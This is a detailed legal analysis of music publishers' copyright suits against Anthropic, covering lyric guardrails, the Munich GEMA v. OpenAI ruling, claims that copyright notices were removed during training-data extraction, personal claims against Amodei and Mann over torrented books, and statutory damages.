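In January 2025 the court in Universal, Concord and ABKCO's first case approved an agreement that required Anthropic to maintain its guardrails, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal*. The agreement also covered new models and let the companies report failures for Anthropic to investigate. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* explains that the agreement settled the immediate dispute over Claude's answers, so Judge Lee considered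 only training when she refused an injunction two months later. The agreement did not resolve whether earlier answers had infringed copyright. Sony and Warner are not parties to it and cannot enforce it.

The dispute over how well the guardrails work concerns how often Claude supplies lyrics in response to ordinary requests and how easily a determined user can defeat the protection. Ahmed and colleagues' results bear mainly on the second question. To answer the first, a court would need a fair sample of prompts on each model, including requests that do not name a song. A filter that blocks "What are the lyrics to 'Redbone'?" may miss lyrics in a chord sheet or a supposedly new song.

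Even a low failure rate could produce many copies. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* illustrates this with a passage that a model reproduces once in every 1,000 prompts. If a million users sent the same prompt, about 1,000 of them would receive the passage.

A company's guardrails can also be used as evidence against it. In October 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the contributory claim in Concord I proceed. The court relied on allegations that the guardrails alerted Anthropic when users asked for the lyrics, and that Anthropic studied cases in which the guardrails had failed. Anthropic said the allegations were "not true".

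On the direct infringement claim, the publishers can reasonably argue that a company able to block a lyric controls whether users receive it. But being able to prevent copying is not the same as causing it, and treating the two as equal would discourage developers from adding guardrails. Effective guardrails would help Anthropic more clearly by reducing the number of infringing answers and weakening the case for an injunction.

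### The Munich ruling on memorised lyrics

A German court has already ruled on several of these questions. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine German songs. Heuking's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) names "Atemlos" and "Männer" among them. GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests.

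On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I largely ruled for GEMA. It granted an injunction and held that OpenAI had to provide information and pay damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court rejected a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also found that writing the lyrics out for a user was a further infringement. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception covered neither the memorisation nor the answers, according to Herbert Smith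 Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

The court also held OpenAI, not the people who typed the prompts, responsible for the answers. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, which draws on the court's press release, the court reasoned that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data and had designed and operated the models, and that the simple prompts did not determine the specific words of the answers. Universal, Concord and ABKCO make almost the same argument in California about selection and control.

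That reasoning is the part of the ruling most likely to help Sony and Warner, although it does not bind an American judge. The finding that a model contains a copy may help them less. German copyright law has specific exceptions but no general fair use defence, so OpenAI had little left to argue once the Munich court found a copy outside those exceptions. In Bartz, however, memorisation alone did not defeat Anthropic's fair use defence. A similar finding against Claude could still matter to the publishers' request for the destruction of infringing copies.

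The Munich decision is not final, and an appeal is pending before the city's Higher Regional Court. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the decision covers only the nine lyrics, and the court expected the European Court of Justice to clarify how the relevant European rules apply when it decides a Hungarian case, C-250/25.

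## Removal of copyright notices and songwriter credits

In Count IV, the publishers accuse Anthropic of removing titles, songwriters' names and copyright notices from their lyrics before training Claude, and of giving users the lyrics without this information. Copying a song and removing its credits are separate wrongs in American law, so Anthropic could be liable for one and not the other. The publishers have fairly good evidence that Anthropic chose software that discards copyright notices. They have weaker evidence that Anthropic did this to hide infringement, or should have known it would.

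### What section 1202 requires

Congress enacted section 1202 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) says the section was originally meant to modernise copyright for the internet by making users aware of the terms attached to a work.

Section 1202(c) defines copyright management information (CMI) as certain kinds of information "conveyed in connection with" copies or displays of a work. For a lyric, these include the title, the writers' names, the copyright owner's name, the copyright notice and any terms of use. The publishers also list the performing artist's name, which fits the definition less well. The statute covers the names of performers whose performance is fixed in the work, and a written lyric contains no performance, but the artist's name might still count as information that identifies the song.

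The publishers plead two violations, and each has two requirements about the defendant's state of mind. Lawyers call this double scienter.

| Element | Removal, § 1202(b)(1) | Distribution, § 1202(b)(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Removing or altering CMI without permission | Distributing works or copies whose CMI someone has removed or altered without permission |
| First state of mind | Intending to remove or alter the CMI | Knowing about the removal or alteration |
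| Second state of mind | Knowing, or having reasonable grounds to know, that this will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement | The same |

The Ninth Circuit read the second requirement strictly in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). CoreLogic's software for property listings removed photographers' names and other data stored inside image files. The photographers argued that this would make infringement easier. The court ruled for CoreLogic because they had shown only a general possibility of this. They needed to show, for instance through a pattern of past conduct, that CoreLogic knew, or had reason to know, that its actions would probably make infringement easier.

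Anthropic can point out that its extraction software, like the software in *Stevens*, dropped the information automatically. But the photographers in *Stevens* were worried about what strangers might do later, while Sony and Warner say that Anthropic was hiding its own infringement. A company is in a better position to know about its own infringement than about what strangers might do.

### How text extractors work

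The code of a web page contains menus, advertisements and links as well as the main text. Text extractors are programs that keep the main text and discard the rest, which engineers call boilerplate. They distinguish the two mainly by layout and language.

The complaint mentions four tools that extract the main text from web pages. jusText splits a page into blocks and keeps long ones with few links and plenty of common words, such as "the" and "of". It classifies short blocks partly by their neighbours. Readability scores sections of the page's code, giving higher scores to long passages and lower scores to sections labelled "footer" or "sidebar". Newspaper looks for the body of a news article and returns the text, title and authors' names separately. Dragnet uses machine learning to tell main content from boilerplate.

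A typical footer is short, full of links and far from the main text, so extractors tend to discard it even if the engineers using them haven't thought about copyright.

### What happens to a lyric page

A licensed page for an invented song, "Tin Roof Morning", might have the title at the top, followed by "Written by Ann Reed and Joe Marsh" and 30 lines of lyrics. The notice "© 2019 Reed Marsh Music" would be directly below the lyrics, and the footer would have a second notice, "© 2026", with the website's name.

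| Step | Information lost | Possible legal significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A crawler saves the whole page | None | A copy of the lyric, but no removal |
| 2. An extractor discards the footer | The website's own notice | Probably not CMI for the song, since it names the website and not the song's owner |
| 3. The extractor discards the line below the lyrics | The song's notice and its owner's name | Removal, if Anthropic intended it |
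| 4. An engineer saves only the body text | The title and the writers' names | Removal, with intention easier to prove because a person chose what to keep |
| 5. Software converts the text into tokens | Normally none | Normally no further removal |
| 6. Claude writes out the lyric without credits | None at this step, because the credits have already gone | Omission from an answer, and perhaps distribution under (b)(3) |

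The difference between steps 2 and 3 could be important because a program that drops the website's footer may keep a notice printed right below the lyrics. The result will vary with each site's design. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say that MusixMatch and LyricFind display CMI with every lyric, as their licences require, but the complaint contains no example of a lyric page before and after extraction. The publishers could produce one by running Newspaper, which is free, on archived pages. Anthropic's stored training text would be better evidence because it would show what the company kept.

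The publishers also allege that Anthropic removes any remaining copyright management information (CMI) at step 5, but they do not explain how. Converting text into tokens normally preserves all of the text, including the © symbol, so this allegation needs more detail.

### The 2021 chat messages

According to Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music, Mann, his co-founder Jared Kaplan and other senior staff compared Newspaper, Readability and jusText in May 2021. In June, Mann and Kaplan decided against jusText because it left too much "useless junk". A chat message allegedly shows they were unhappy that jusText left in an owner's name and a "© 2019" notice from the footer of a scraped page. The publishers say the founders called Newspaper "a significant improvement". They take these quotations from two documents in the Concord I file.

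This is good evidence for the first state of mind, that the removal was intentional. If the account is accurate, two founders saw that one tool kept copyright notices and another removed them, and they chose the second.

The founders' objection is less clear. "Useless junk" could mean everything that jusText left behind, and the publishers make the link to copyright notices in their own words. They also don't say that the page contained a lyric. The full conversation would show whether the notice was the main complaint or just an example of a footer.

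jusText's documentation says that the program discards any block containing a © symbol, so it should have removed the notice. Anthropic may have used a modified version, or the page may have encoded the symbol unusually. Either way, rejecting jusText would have been an odd choice if the founders mainly wanted to remove copyright notices.

The publishers try to show a longer pattern by citing two datasets, WebText and WebText2, that Amodei helped build at OpenAI before founding Anthropic. His team used Dragnet and Newspaper for WebText. He then worked on WebText2 with Mann, Kaplan and other future Anthropic staff, using Newspaper. This suggests that they knew what the tools did. But the researchers named the tools in papers published in 2019 and 2020, which they probably would not have done if they thought they were hiding something.

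The publishers add that Anthropic knew the creators of The Pile had used such tools, because its researchers cited the paper that described them. This supports the publishers' argument only in part, because Gao and colleagues, who created The Pile, extracted its Common Crawl pages with jusText, the tool that Anthropic allegedly rejected because it left copyright notices in.

### Cleaning or concealment

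AI developers have an ordinary reason to remove footers from training data. The same few lines can appear on thousands of pages of a website, and a model trained on them uses computing power to learn to write footers. The publishers partly accept this, since they allege that Anthropic wanted to stop its models "overweighting" copyright management information (CMI).

The publishers argue that Claude would probably have printed copyright notices beside the lyrics if the notices had been in its training data, and that this would have given copyright owners direct evidence of copying. They also allege that removing the notices made the songs harder to find there.

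In March 2025, Judge Chhabria let a similar claim proceed in *Kadrey*. The authors alleged that Meta had stripped copyright information from their books so that the output of its Llama models would not reveal what they had been trained on. Chhabria called this inference "reasonable, if not particularly strong".

The theory has weaknesses when applied to lyrics. A user who asks Claude for "Uptown Funk" already knows the title, and a publisher that sees the answer will recognise its song without a notice. The notice would matter more when a user asks for a new song and unknowingly receives lines from an existing one. Removing notices from the training data would hide little, because outsiders could not inspect the data anyway and anyone who gains access through discovery can search for the lyrics.

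But the publishers do not have to prove that Anthropic meant to conceal infringement. It is enough that Anthropic had reasonable grounds to know that removal would conceal it, so a sincere wish to tidy the data is not a complete defence. The publishers could combine the chat messages with the internal remarks about how much models memorise. An engineer who knew that a model would recite lyrics, and that it had never seen their credits, had some reason to expect uncredited copies. The publishers would need to show when Anthropic's staff understood this. Anthropic chose Newspaper in June 2021, almost two years before the first public version of Claude, but the publishers allege that it still uses the same techniques for its newest models.

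Evidence of how selectively Anthropic's software cleaned the text would help settle the matter. If it discarded menus, advertisements and copyright notices alike, the innocent explanation is probably right. A rule that targeted lines containing the word "copyright" would be much harder to explain, particularly in scanned songbooks, where the notice appears beside the song rather than in a web footer. A court could also ask why Anthropic did not store titles and authors separately, since the Newspaper tool supplies them.

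The claim also depends on fair use. If copying a lyric to train a model is lawful, removing its copyright notice can't conceal infringement in training. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on the CMI claim for that reason in June 2025, after finding that Meta's training was fair use. Sony and Warner could reply that the removal also concealed infringement in Claude's answers. Judge Lee could find those answers unlawful even if the training was fair use.

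### The Ninth Circuit's decision in Doe v. GitHub

The Ninth Circuit decided *Doe v. GitHub* on 16 September 2026, 19 days after the publishers filed their complaint. GitHub is a Microsoft-owned service on which programmers store and share code. Copilot and Codex are AI tools, trained on millions of GitHub projects, that write code in response to prompts. Many of these projects had open-source licences, which typically let others reuse the code if they include the author's name and copyright notice.

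A group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the required information, and gave examples of "essentially verbatim" copies.

Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the programmers' CMI claim because the copies were not identical to the originals. Sinatra (2024), in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, says this "identicality" rule requires the work missing the CMI to be identical to the original. In September 2024 Judge Tigar allowed an early appeal. The programmers argued that section 1202(b) contains no such rule. The companies replied that identicality was a distraction, because the section applies only if someone removed or altered the CMI on an existing work.

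In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit held that the programmers could sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but it upheld the dismissal. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote that, by the programmers' own account, Copilot and Codex do not remove copyright management information from an existing copy but "create new works that never contained that information".

This approach makes the degree of similarity less important. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting the companies, quotes the court as requiring plaintiffs to allege that defendants "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works". It adds that the court did not make close copies automatically immune, and that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. Anthropic therefore could not avoid liability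 for removing a lyric's credits by also changing a few of its words. However, an exact lyric in one of Claude's answers does not by itself show that anyone removed the credits.

Claude's answers can still infringe copyright even if they are "new works". A newly generated text can reproduce an old lyric and so violate the ordinary rights of reproduction and display, which the publishers assert in Count III. CCIA itself acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to copyright liability. The decision rejects a general duty to put credits on text that a model generates. Six months earlier, Bersh had described section 1202 as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its CMI too. That is now too broad a description of the law in California.

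Sony and Warner's allegations about Claude's answers look much like the programmers'. The publishers say that Claude writes their lyrics word for word and omits the information that accompanies authorised versions. They need further evidence that this information was removed, and the obvious place to look for it is the training data.

### What the decision leaves open for training

The programmers also argued that the companies had removed CMI while preparing code for training, which the court called the "input" theory. Judge Miller and his colleagues declined to consider it because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it.

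Sony and Warner have pleaded this theory openly and named the software, so they avoid the programmers' procedural mistake. Their claim also starts from an actual copy, the page a crawler saved with its title, credits and notices.

Anthropic could still argue that extraction removes nothing, because the program writes the saved page's main text into a new file and leaves the original page unchanged. The publishers can answer that nearly all digital editing works this way. If making a new file were enough to avoid section 1202(b), a pirate could crop a photographer's name from a copy of a picture and say that the original was intact. The publishers seem to have the better argument, but the Ninth Circuit has not ruled on the question.

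Other plaintiffs have struggled with similar claims. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California federal judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta removed copyright management information from art used to train AI, but the artist may try again.

### The distribution claim

The second violation that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music allege, under section 1202(b)(3), applies only if Anthropic distributed works or copies. The publishers suggest three ways it did so, and all of them have problems.

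The publishers first say that Anthropic copied datasets from which other people had removed the copyright management information (CMI). But distribution normally means supplying copies to others, and somebody who downloads a dataset is receiving a copy. Training a model on the text on the company's own computers does not obviously supply copies to anyone either.

The publishers also refer to torrenting, which might involve distribution if Anthropic uploaded files. But elsewhere in the complaint they say that the pirated songbooks contained CMI for each song. If the notices were still in the books, Anthropic did not distribute the books without them. Count IV also covers only the songs in Exhibit B, while the songs Anthropic allegedly torrented are in Exhibit A, although the same song could appear in both.

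Claude's answers do reach other people. The publishers allege that Anthropic removed the CMI before training, knew that Claude would memorise the lyrics and then supplied them to users without credits. This connects the missing credits to an earlier removal, which the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* had not properly argued. Anthropic will argue that even if it removed CMI from the training copy, the answer is a new work that never had any. The Ninth Circuit's wording supports that argument, but the court did not consider a case in which the plaintiffs had properly alleged both the removal and the later supply without credits.

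### The CMI claim in Concord I

Judge Lee dismissed the first version of the CMI claim by Universal, Concord and ABKCO, but in October 2025 she let the amended version proceed. That ruling shows that a CMI claim can survive a motion to dismiss in her court, but it came almost a year before the decision in *Doe v. GitHub*.

Anthropic has asked the judge to reject the CMI claim at summary judgment, while the three companies' own motion covers only direct infringement and fair use. On 17 September 2026, the day after the Ninth Circuit decided Doe v. GitHub, Anthropic drew the judge's attention to the decision. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that the company said the decision bore on both sides' DMCA arguments and offered to file a short additional brief.

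Universal, Concord and ABKCO answered Anthropic's CMI arguments in a brief filed before the Ninth Circuit ruled. They can respond that the new decision concerns omissions from a model's answers and leaves removal during training undecided. They can also point to evidence from discovery, including the 2021 chat messages, whereas the programmers lost on their complaint alone. At summary judgment, however, they need enough evidence for a jury to find both states of mind, and *Stevens*, also a summary judgment case, shows that proving removal is not enough.

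Judge Lee appears not to have ruled on the motions by early December. Anthropic has meanwhile relied on *Doe v. GitHub* against BMG, and had already challenged the CMI claim in Concord II in August, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). In Concord I, Lee could reject the claim over Claude's answers and send the claim over training to a jury. Sony and Warner would probably find that result tolerable, since they seek up to $25,000 for each CMI violation and their best evidence concerns what Anthropic did to the lyrics before training Claude on them.

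## The claims against Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann personally

An employee who infringes copyright at work is personally liable for it, even if the employer is liable too. Limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts, but it doesn't protect anyone from liability for wrongs they committed themselves. Sony and Warner can therefore sue Amodei and Mann without showing that Anthropic is a sham or unable to pay, but they have to prove what each man did.

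### Copying, directing and holding office

Suppose a print shop employee scans a pirated songbook on his manager's orders, and the shop's chairman knows nothing about it. The employee is a direct infringer, even if he thought the scan was legal. The manager can be liable for ordering the copy. The chairman is not liable just for being chairman, but he might be vicariously liable if he profited from the copying and could have stopped it. Sony and Warner have not made that kind of claim.

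In *Committee for Idaho's High Desert v. Yost* (1996), a dispute over the use of an environmental group's name, the Ninth Circuit said that a corporate officer is normally liable for wrongs that he "authorizes or directs or in which he participates", even when acting for the company. In *Davis v. Metro Productions* (1989), the court observed that officers found personally liable had typically been the "guiding spirit" or "central figure" in the wrongdoing.

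Sony and Warner appear to have chosen their defendants with this distinction in mind. They allege that Mann also consulted Jared Kaplan, another founder, before downloading LibGen, but they have not sued Kaplan.

### Why it matters that the men face only two counts

Amodei and Mann are defendants only in Counts I and II, the claims of direct and contributory infringement through torrenting. These counts cover only the songs in Exhibit A, so neither man would owe damages for the tens of thousands of songs in Exhibit B, even if Judge Lee decided that training Claude on them was unlawful.

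If the torrenting claims fail, for example because the publishers sued too late, both men would leave the case, but Anthropic would remain a defendant.

The publishers could have brought more claims against Mann. He allegedly downloaded Books3 himself and helped choose the software that removed copyright notices, but they bring the claims over that conduct only against Anthropic. They may have preferred to focus on torrenting, which Judge Alsup had already refused to excuse as fair use.

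The two men's positions also differ under Count II. Contributory infringement requires that someone else infringed, so Mann cannot be contributorily liable for his own LibGen download.

| Download | Mann's alleged role | Amodei's alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| LibGen, June 2021 | Torrented the books himself (Count I) | Approved and directed Mann's torrenting (Counts I and II) |
| PiLiMi, July 2022 | Directed other employees to torrent (Counts I and II) | Approved and directed the torrenting (Counts I and II) |

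### The evidence against Mann

The case against Mann is strongest on LibGen. In Bartz, Judge Alsup named him as the person who downloaded the books, and Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music quote him calling the program that monitored his disk space "a cute little libgen babysitter". If the publishers prove that their songs were in the files and fair use does not apply, the fact that he was working for Anthropic will not be a defense.

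The publishers also cite Mann's testimony in Bartz. He said he had discussed the legality of torrenting LibGen with Anthropic's lawyers, but he would not say under oath whether it was "exactly lawful or not". His answer was evasive, but he did not admit knowing that the download was illegal.

His history at OpenAI is better evidence of what he knew. According to the publishers, Mann had already downloaded part of LibGen there for AI training and discussed it with Amodei and Tom Brown, another future Anthropic founder. They also allege that Amodei and Mann compiled two datasets of pirated books at OpenAI, called "books1" and "books2". The publishers are not suing over those datasets, but the allegations make it harder for either man to say he did not understand what a pirate library was.

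The evidence on PiLiMi is weaker. Mann sent colleagues a link to the library with the message "[J]ust in time!", and other employees then torrented the files. The publishers say he "expressly directed" them to do so but quote no instruction. A jury could take a founder's enthusiastic message as encouragement to download, particularly after he had downloaded LibGen himself. It could also find that he was passing on news and that someone else decided to download the files. The complaint does not name the employees who downloaded them, and their testimony could settle the question.

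Mann answered the claims against him in Concord II rather than trying to have them dismissed, and he later amended his answer. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic II* reports that the amended answer lists fair use as his first defence and disputes that certain books the publishers named contained their lyrics. He can make both arguments without denying the download.

### The evidence that Amodei approved the torrenting

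The case against Amodei depends on his authority over the people who operated BitTorrent, and on three kinds of evidence that he exercised that authority. Nobody alleges that he operated BitTorrent himself.

The first is an internal policy. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music allege that it required Mann and others to get Amodei's express approval before obtaining or using a new dataset to develop models. They cite the same Bartz transcript that they cite for Mann's testimony about legality. The policy would be weak evidence on its own because it shows only what was supposed to happen.

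The second is Mann's answer in Concord II, which fills that gap for LibGen. According to the publishers, Mann admitted in his answer that he had discussed getting the LibGen data with Amodei and other colleagues, and said that Amodei approved it. This is the most important evidence against Amodei because Mann is the person who asked for permission.

The third is Amodei's statement about buying books. The publishers cite Judge Alsup's account, in which Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic could have bought them from many places and wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". This gives him a motive for approving the download, but it does not show when he approved it or what he was told about LibGen.

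The publishers also say that "Anthropic's own Archive Team" had called LibGen a "blatant violation of copyright". They would need to show that Amodei saw this description. They would also need to show who wrote it, because an independent group of volunteer archivists is called Archive Team too.

Most of this evidence concerns LibGen. For PiLiMi, the publishers cite an internal description of its source as "a popular (and illegal) library", but they cite no message or testimony that Amodei approved the download. They can argue that the approval policy still applied a year later. A jury might accept that inference, though it would be more convincing if an employee remembered asking him.

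In January, Universal, Concord and ABKCO alleged that Amodei "personally discussed and authorized" the torrenting. Sony and Warner now go further and say that Mann acted "at Dr. Amodei's direction". Mann's answer, as the publishers quote it, supports the claim that Amodei approved the torrenting. If Mann proposed the download and Amodei agreed, "direction" is a rather strong word for Amodei's role.

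The publishers could also have trouble using Mann's answer against Amodei at trial. A party's own statement is admissible against that party, so they can use the answer against Mann, and probably against Anthropic as his employer. Amodei is a separate defendant, so it is not automatically admissible against him. The simplest solution would be to call Mann as a witness and ask him under oath who approved the download.

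### Amodei's argument that he copied nothing

On 3 August 2026 Amodei asked Judge Lee to dismiss the direct infringement claim against him in Concord II. He used his own lawyers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Dario Amodei seeks dismissal of direct infringement claim* (2026). Music Business Worldwide quotes their main argument, that the complaint "asserts zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself". The lawyers said that the complaint's nearly 200 paragraphs describe copying by other people, and that the allegations about Amodei "sound only in contributory infringement".

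Universal, Concord and ABKCO replied on 31 August. They argued that a chief executive is directly liable when he authorises or directs the copying, and alleged that Amodei directed employees to torrent from both libraries, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss* (2026).

The disagreement is partly about labels, but the label affects what the publishers must prove, because only contributory infringement requires intent.

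Under *Yost*, authorising a wrong is enough to make an officer personally liable, which supports the publishers. But the rule only prevents officers from avoiding liability by arguing that they acted for the company. It does not settle whether an officer who authorises copying has infringed directly or contributed to someone else's infringement.

The Ninth Circuit came closer to answering that in *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994), a dispute over foreign video sales of the Beatles film *Yellow Submarine*. Section 106 gives copyright owners the exclusive right "to do and to authorize" the acts it lists. The court concluded that Congress added "to authorize" to confirm that contributory infringers are liable, although the wording seems to make authorising an infringement in itself. On the court's reading, the claim over approving Mann's download belongs under Count II.

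*Perfect 10 v. Giganews*, which requires a direct infringer to have directly caused the copying, also mostly favours Amodei. The publishers could rely on *VHT v. Zillow*, under which instigating a copy may satisfy this test. They would then need evidence that the download was Amodei's idea, or at least that he initiated it, but Mann's account suggests that Mann brought the idea to him.

The publishers might also argue that an employer is directly responsible for what its employees do. That applies to Anthropic, which employed Mann, but Amodei was only his superior. The law does not treat an employee's act as a superior's own simply because the superior is senior.

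Amodei therefore seems to have the better argument on Count I, although *Subafilms* concerned copying abroad and did not involve a manager and his staff. Judge Lee dismissed the claim against him in November, with permission to amend.

Sony and Warner filed their complaint 25 days after his motion, with the same lead law firm. They allege his "knowledge, approval, and participation" in the LibGen download, but describe nothing he did beyond discussing and approving it. His argument therefore applies almost unchanged to their Count I.

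### Contributory infringement after Cox v. Sony

Amodei did not ask the judge to dismiss the contributory claim in Concord II, so he would remain a defendant even if the judge granted his motion in full. This does not mean he accepts the claim, but his argument on direct infringement depended on saying that the allegations belonged under contributory infringement.

The Supreme Court had narrowed this kind of liability in March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers used BitTorrent to share music. Cox had received many notices identifying infringing accounts but kept serving some of those accounts. In 2019, a jury held Cox liable and awarded the record companies $1 billion.

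The Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that the provider of a service is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways:

- by showing that the provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it;
- by showing that the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use.

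Continuing to serve customers known to infringe is not enough to create liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had unnecessarily ruled out other grounds of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

Amodei and Mann did not supply a service to the employees who torrented, so the publishers have to rely on inducement. An order to download books known to be pirated would be a very clear example, because a manager who gives that order wants the copying to happen. Cox, by contrast, sold internet access for any purpose and never asked its subscribers to infringe.

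It is less clear whether approval counts as inducement. Amodei could say that Mann already wanted the books and that he just didn't object. But if the policy existed, Mann needed Amodei's approval, so granting it was a deliberate step that made the download possible. Judge Lee would probably accept this as inducement at the pleading stage. At trial, the publishers would have a stronger case with evidence that Amodei urged Mann to get the books.

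*Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, another case in the same district, gives the publishers some support. Authors accused the chipmaker Nvidia of giving customers scripts to obtain a dataset that contained pirated books. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit* reports that Nvidia relied on *Cox* and that Judge Jon Tigar denied its motion to dismiss. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he held that advertising is only one example of inducement, so the authors did not have to allege any. By the same reasoning, a private instruction to a colleague could be inducement.

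The publishers might go further and argue that *Cox* does not limit their claim at all, because that case concerned companies that serve the public. MLex suggested a similar limit on *Cox* in its report on *Kadrey*, noting that the authors in *Kadrey* objected to Meta's own use of BitTorrent and not to what an internet provider's subscribers did. The argument is reasonable, but the publishers may not need it if they can prove that either man gave an order.

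It is harder to say whether the two men had to know that the copying was illegal. In patent law, the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that a person who induces infringement must know that the act infringes. If copyright law follows the same rule, Amodei and Mann could argue that they believed fair use allowed Anthropic to download books for AI research, a question no court had ruled on in 2021. The internal descriptions of the libraries as illegal would weaken this argument, though the men could have known that the libraries were illegal and still believed that copying from them was lawful.

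If Mann argued in his defence that he relied on Anthropic's lawyers, the publishers could demand to see the advice, because a defendant normally cannot use legal advice as a defence and keep it secret. Anthropic might well object, since the right to keep the advice confidential probably belongs to the company.

### What naming the two men changes

The publishers probably did not sue Amodei and Mann to get more money. Under section 504(c) of the Copyright Act, infringers who are jointly liable for a work share one award of statutory damages. The publishers could collect the full award for a song from any of the three defendants, but only once. Anthropic can afford to pay far more than either founder. Personal liability would matter financially if the company could not pay or if a court held only the individuals responsible, but neither seems likely.

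Suing individuals can produce evidence, because a defendant has to admit or deny each allegation in a complaint or ask the court to dismiss it. Mann's statement that Amodei approved the LibGen download exists because Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Mann personally.

Naming Amodei should also make it easier to question him under oath. Courts often protect senior executives from depositions unless they have unique first-hand knowledge and the other side has already tried less intrusive ways to get the information. In Concord I, where Amodei is not a defendant, the court found that he was "an active participant in Anthropic's development of its AI tools" but refused to order his deposition until other senior managers had testified, according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement* (2025).

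In December 2025, after questioning Mann and Kaplan, the music publishers renewed their request to question Amodei and offered to do so in the evening or at a weekend. Anthropic objected that Amodei had made none of the relevant business decisions alone and that several witnesses had said he was not involved in day-to-day decisions on those issues. It also accused the publishers of deliberately not asking Mann, who had spoken to Amodei to prepare to testify for the company. The publishers pointed out that the court in *Kadrey* had ordered Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to testify.

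A judge would probably find Anthropic's objections much weaker in the Sony and Warner case, because what Amodei knew and approved is central to Count II and he is the best witness on both. The court could still limit the length and subjects of his deposition.

Anthropic probably pays Amodei and Mann's legal costs. Delaware law, which governs the company's internal affairs, lets it cover an officer's costs and damages if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests. California also requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs or following instructions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. Evidence that Mann knew the downloads were illegal could therefore both strengthen the publishers' case against him and weaken his right to be reimbursed.

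The two men's interests may also conflict. Mann has an incentive to say he had permission, while Amodei benefits if Mann made the decision. That may be one reason Amodei has his own lawyers.

The personal claims probably add to the pressure to settle, since a chief executive has reasons to avoid a public trial about what he approved. Anthropic would want any agreement to release both founders. The publishers in Concord I pointed out that Anthropic settled Bartz a few days before Amodei's scheduled deposition. The deposition may have influenced that settlement, but Anthropic was also facing a trial over millions of pirated books, which was reason enough to settle.

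## Damages of up to $150,000 per song

Statutory damages let a copyright owner collect money within a range fixed by law, without proving what it lost. Sony and Warner would find it hard to prove how many songbook sales the downloads replaced or how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from lyrics. They have kept the option of claiming their actual losses and Anthropic's profits instead, and Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act lets them choose at any time before final judgment.

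The legal treatise chapter *Statutory Damages* explains that the range of statutory damages depends on the infringer's state of mind. Section 1203 sets a separate range for violations involving copyright management information (CMI).

| Finding | Range |
|---|---|
| Infringement | $750 to $30,000 per work |
| Wilful infringement | Up to $150,000 per work |
| Innocent infringement | As little as $200 per work |
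| CMI violation | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |

The $200 minimum is unlikely to help Anthropic, which would have to prove that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing. Section 401(d) also generally rules out this argument if the defendant had access to published copies with a proper copyright notice, which licensed songbooks usually carry.

### Who decides the amount

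Under the statute, "the court" sets the amount of damages, but in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) the Supreme Court held that either side can insist on a jury. Feltner, who owned television stations, had appealed a judge's award of $8.8 million for 440 episodes. After the ruling, a jury awarded $31.68 million, or $72,000 per episode.

Sony and Warner have demanded a jury trial. Jurors can choose any figure within the range, and the Ninth Circuit allows them to use damages to punish and deter as well as compensate. In 2019, the jury in *Cox* awarded about $99,830 for each of 10,017 works, but the record companies later lost the case on appeal.

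Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music already argue in their complaint that the $1.5 billion Bartz settlement is too small to deter a company worth $2 trillion. The $2 trillion figure comes from an August 2026 article about the valuation Anthropic was seeking in a share offering. Elsewhere in the complaint, the publishers use $965 billion, the valuation from Anthropic's May funding round. The settlement is less than 0.2% of either figure.

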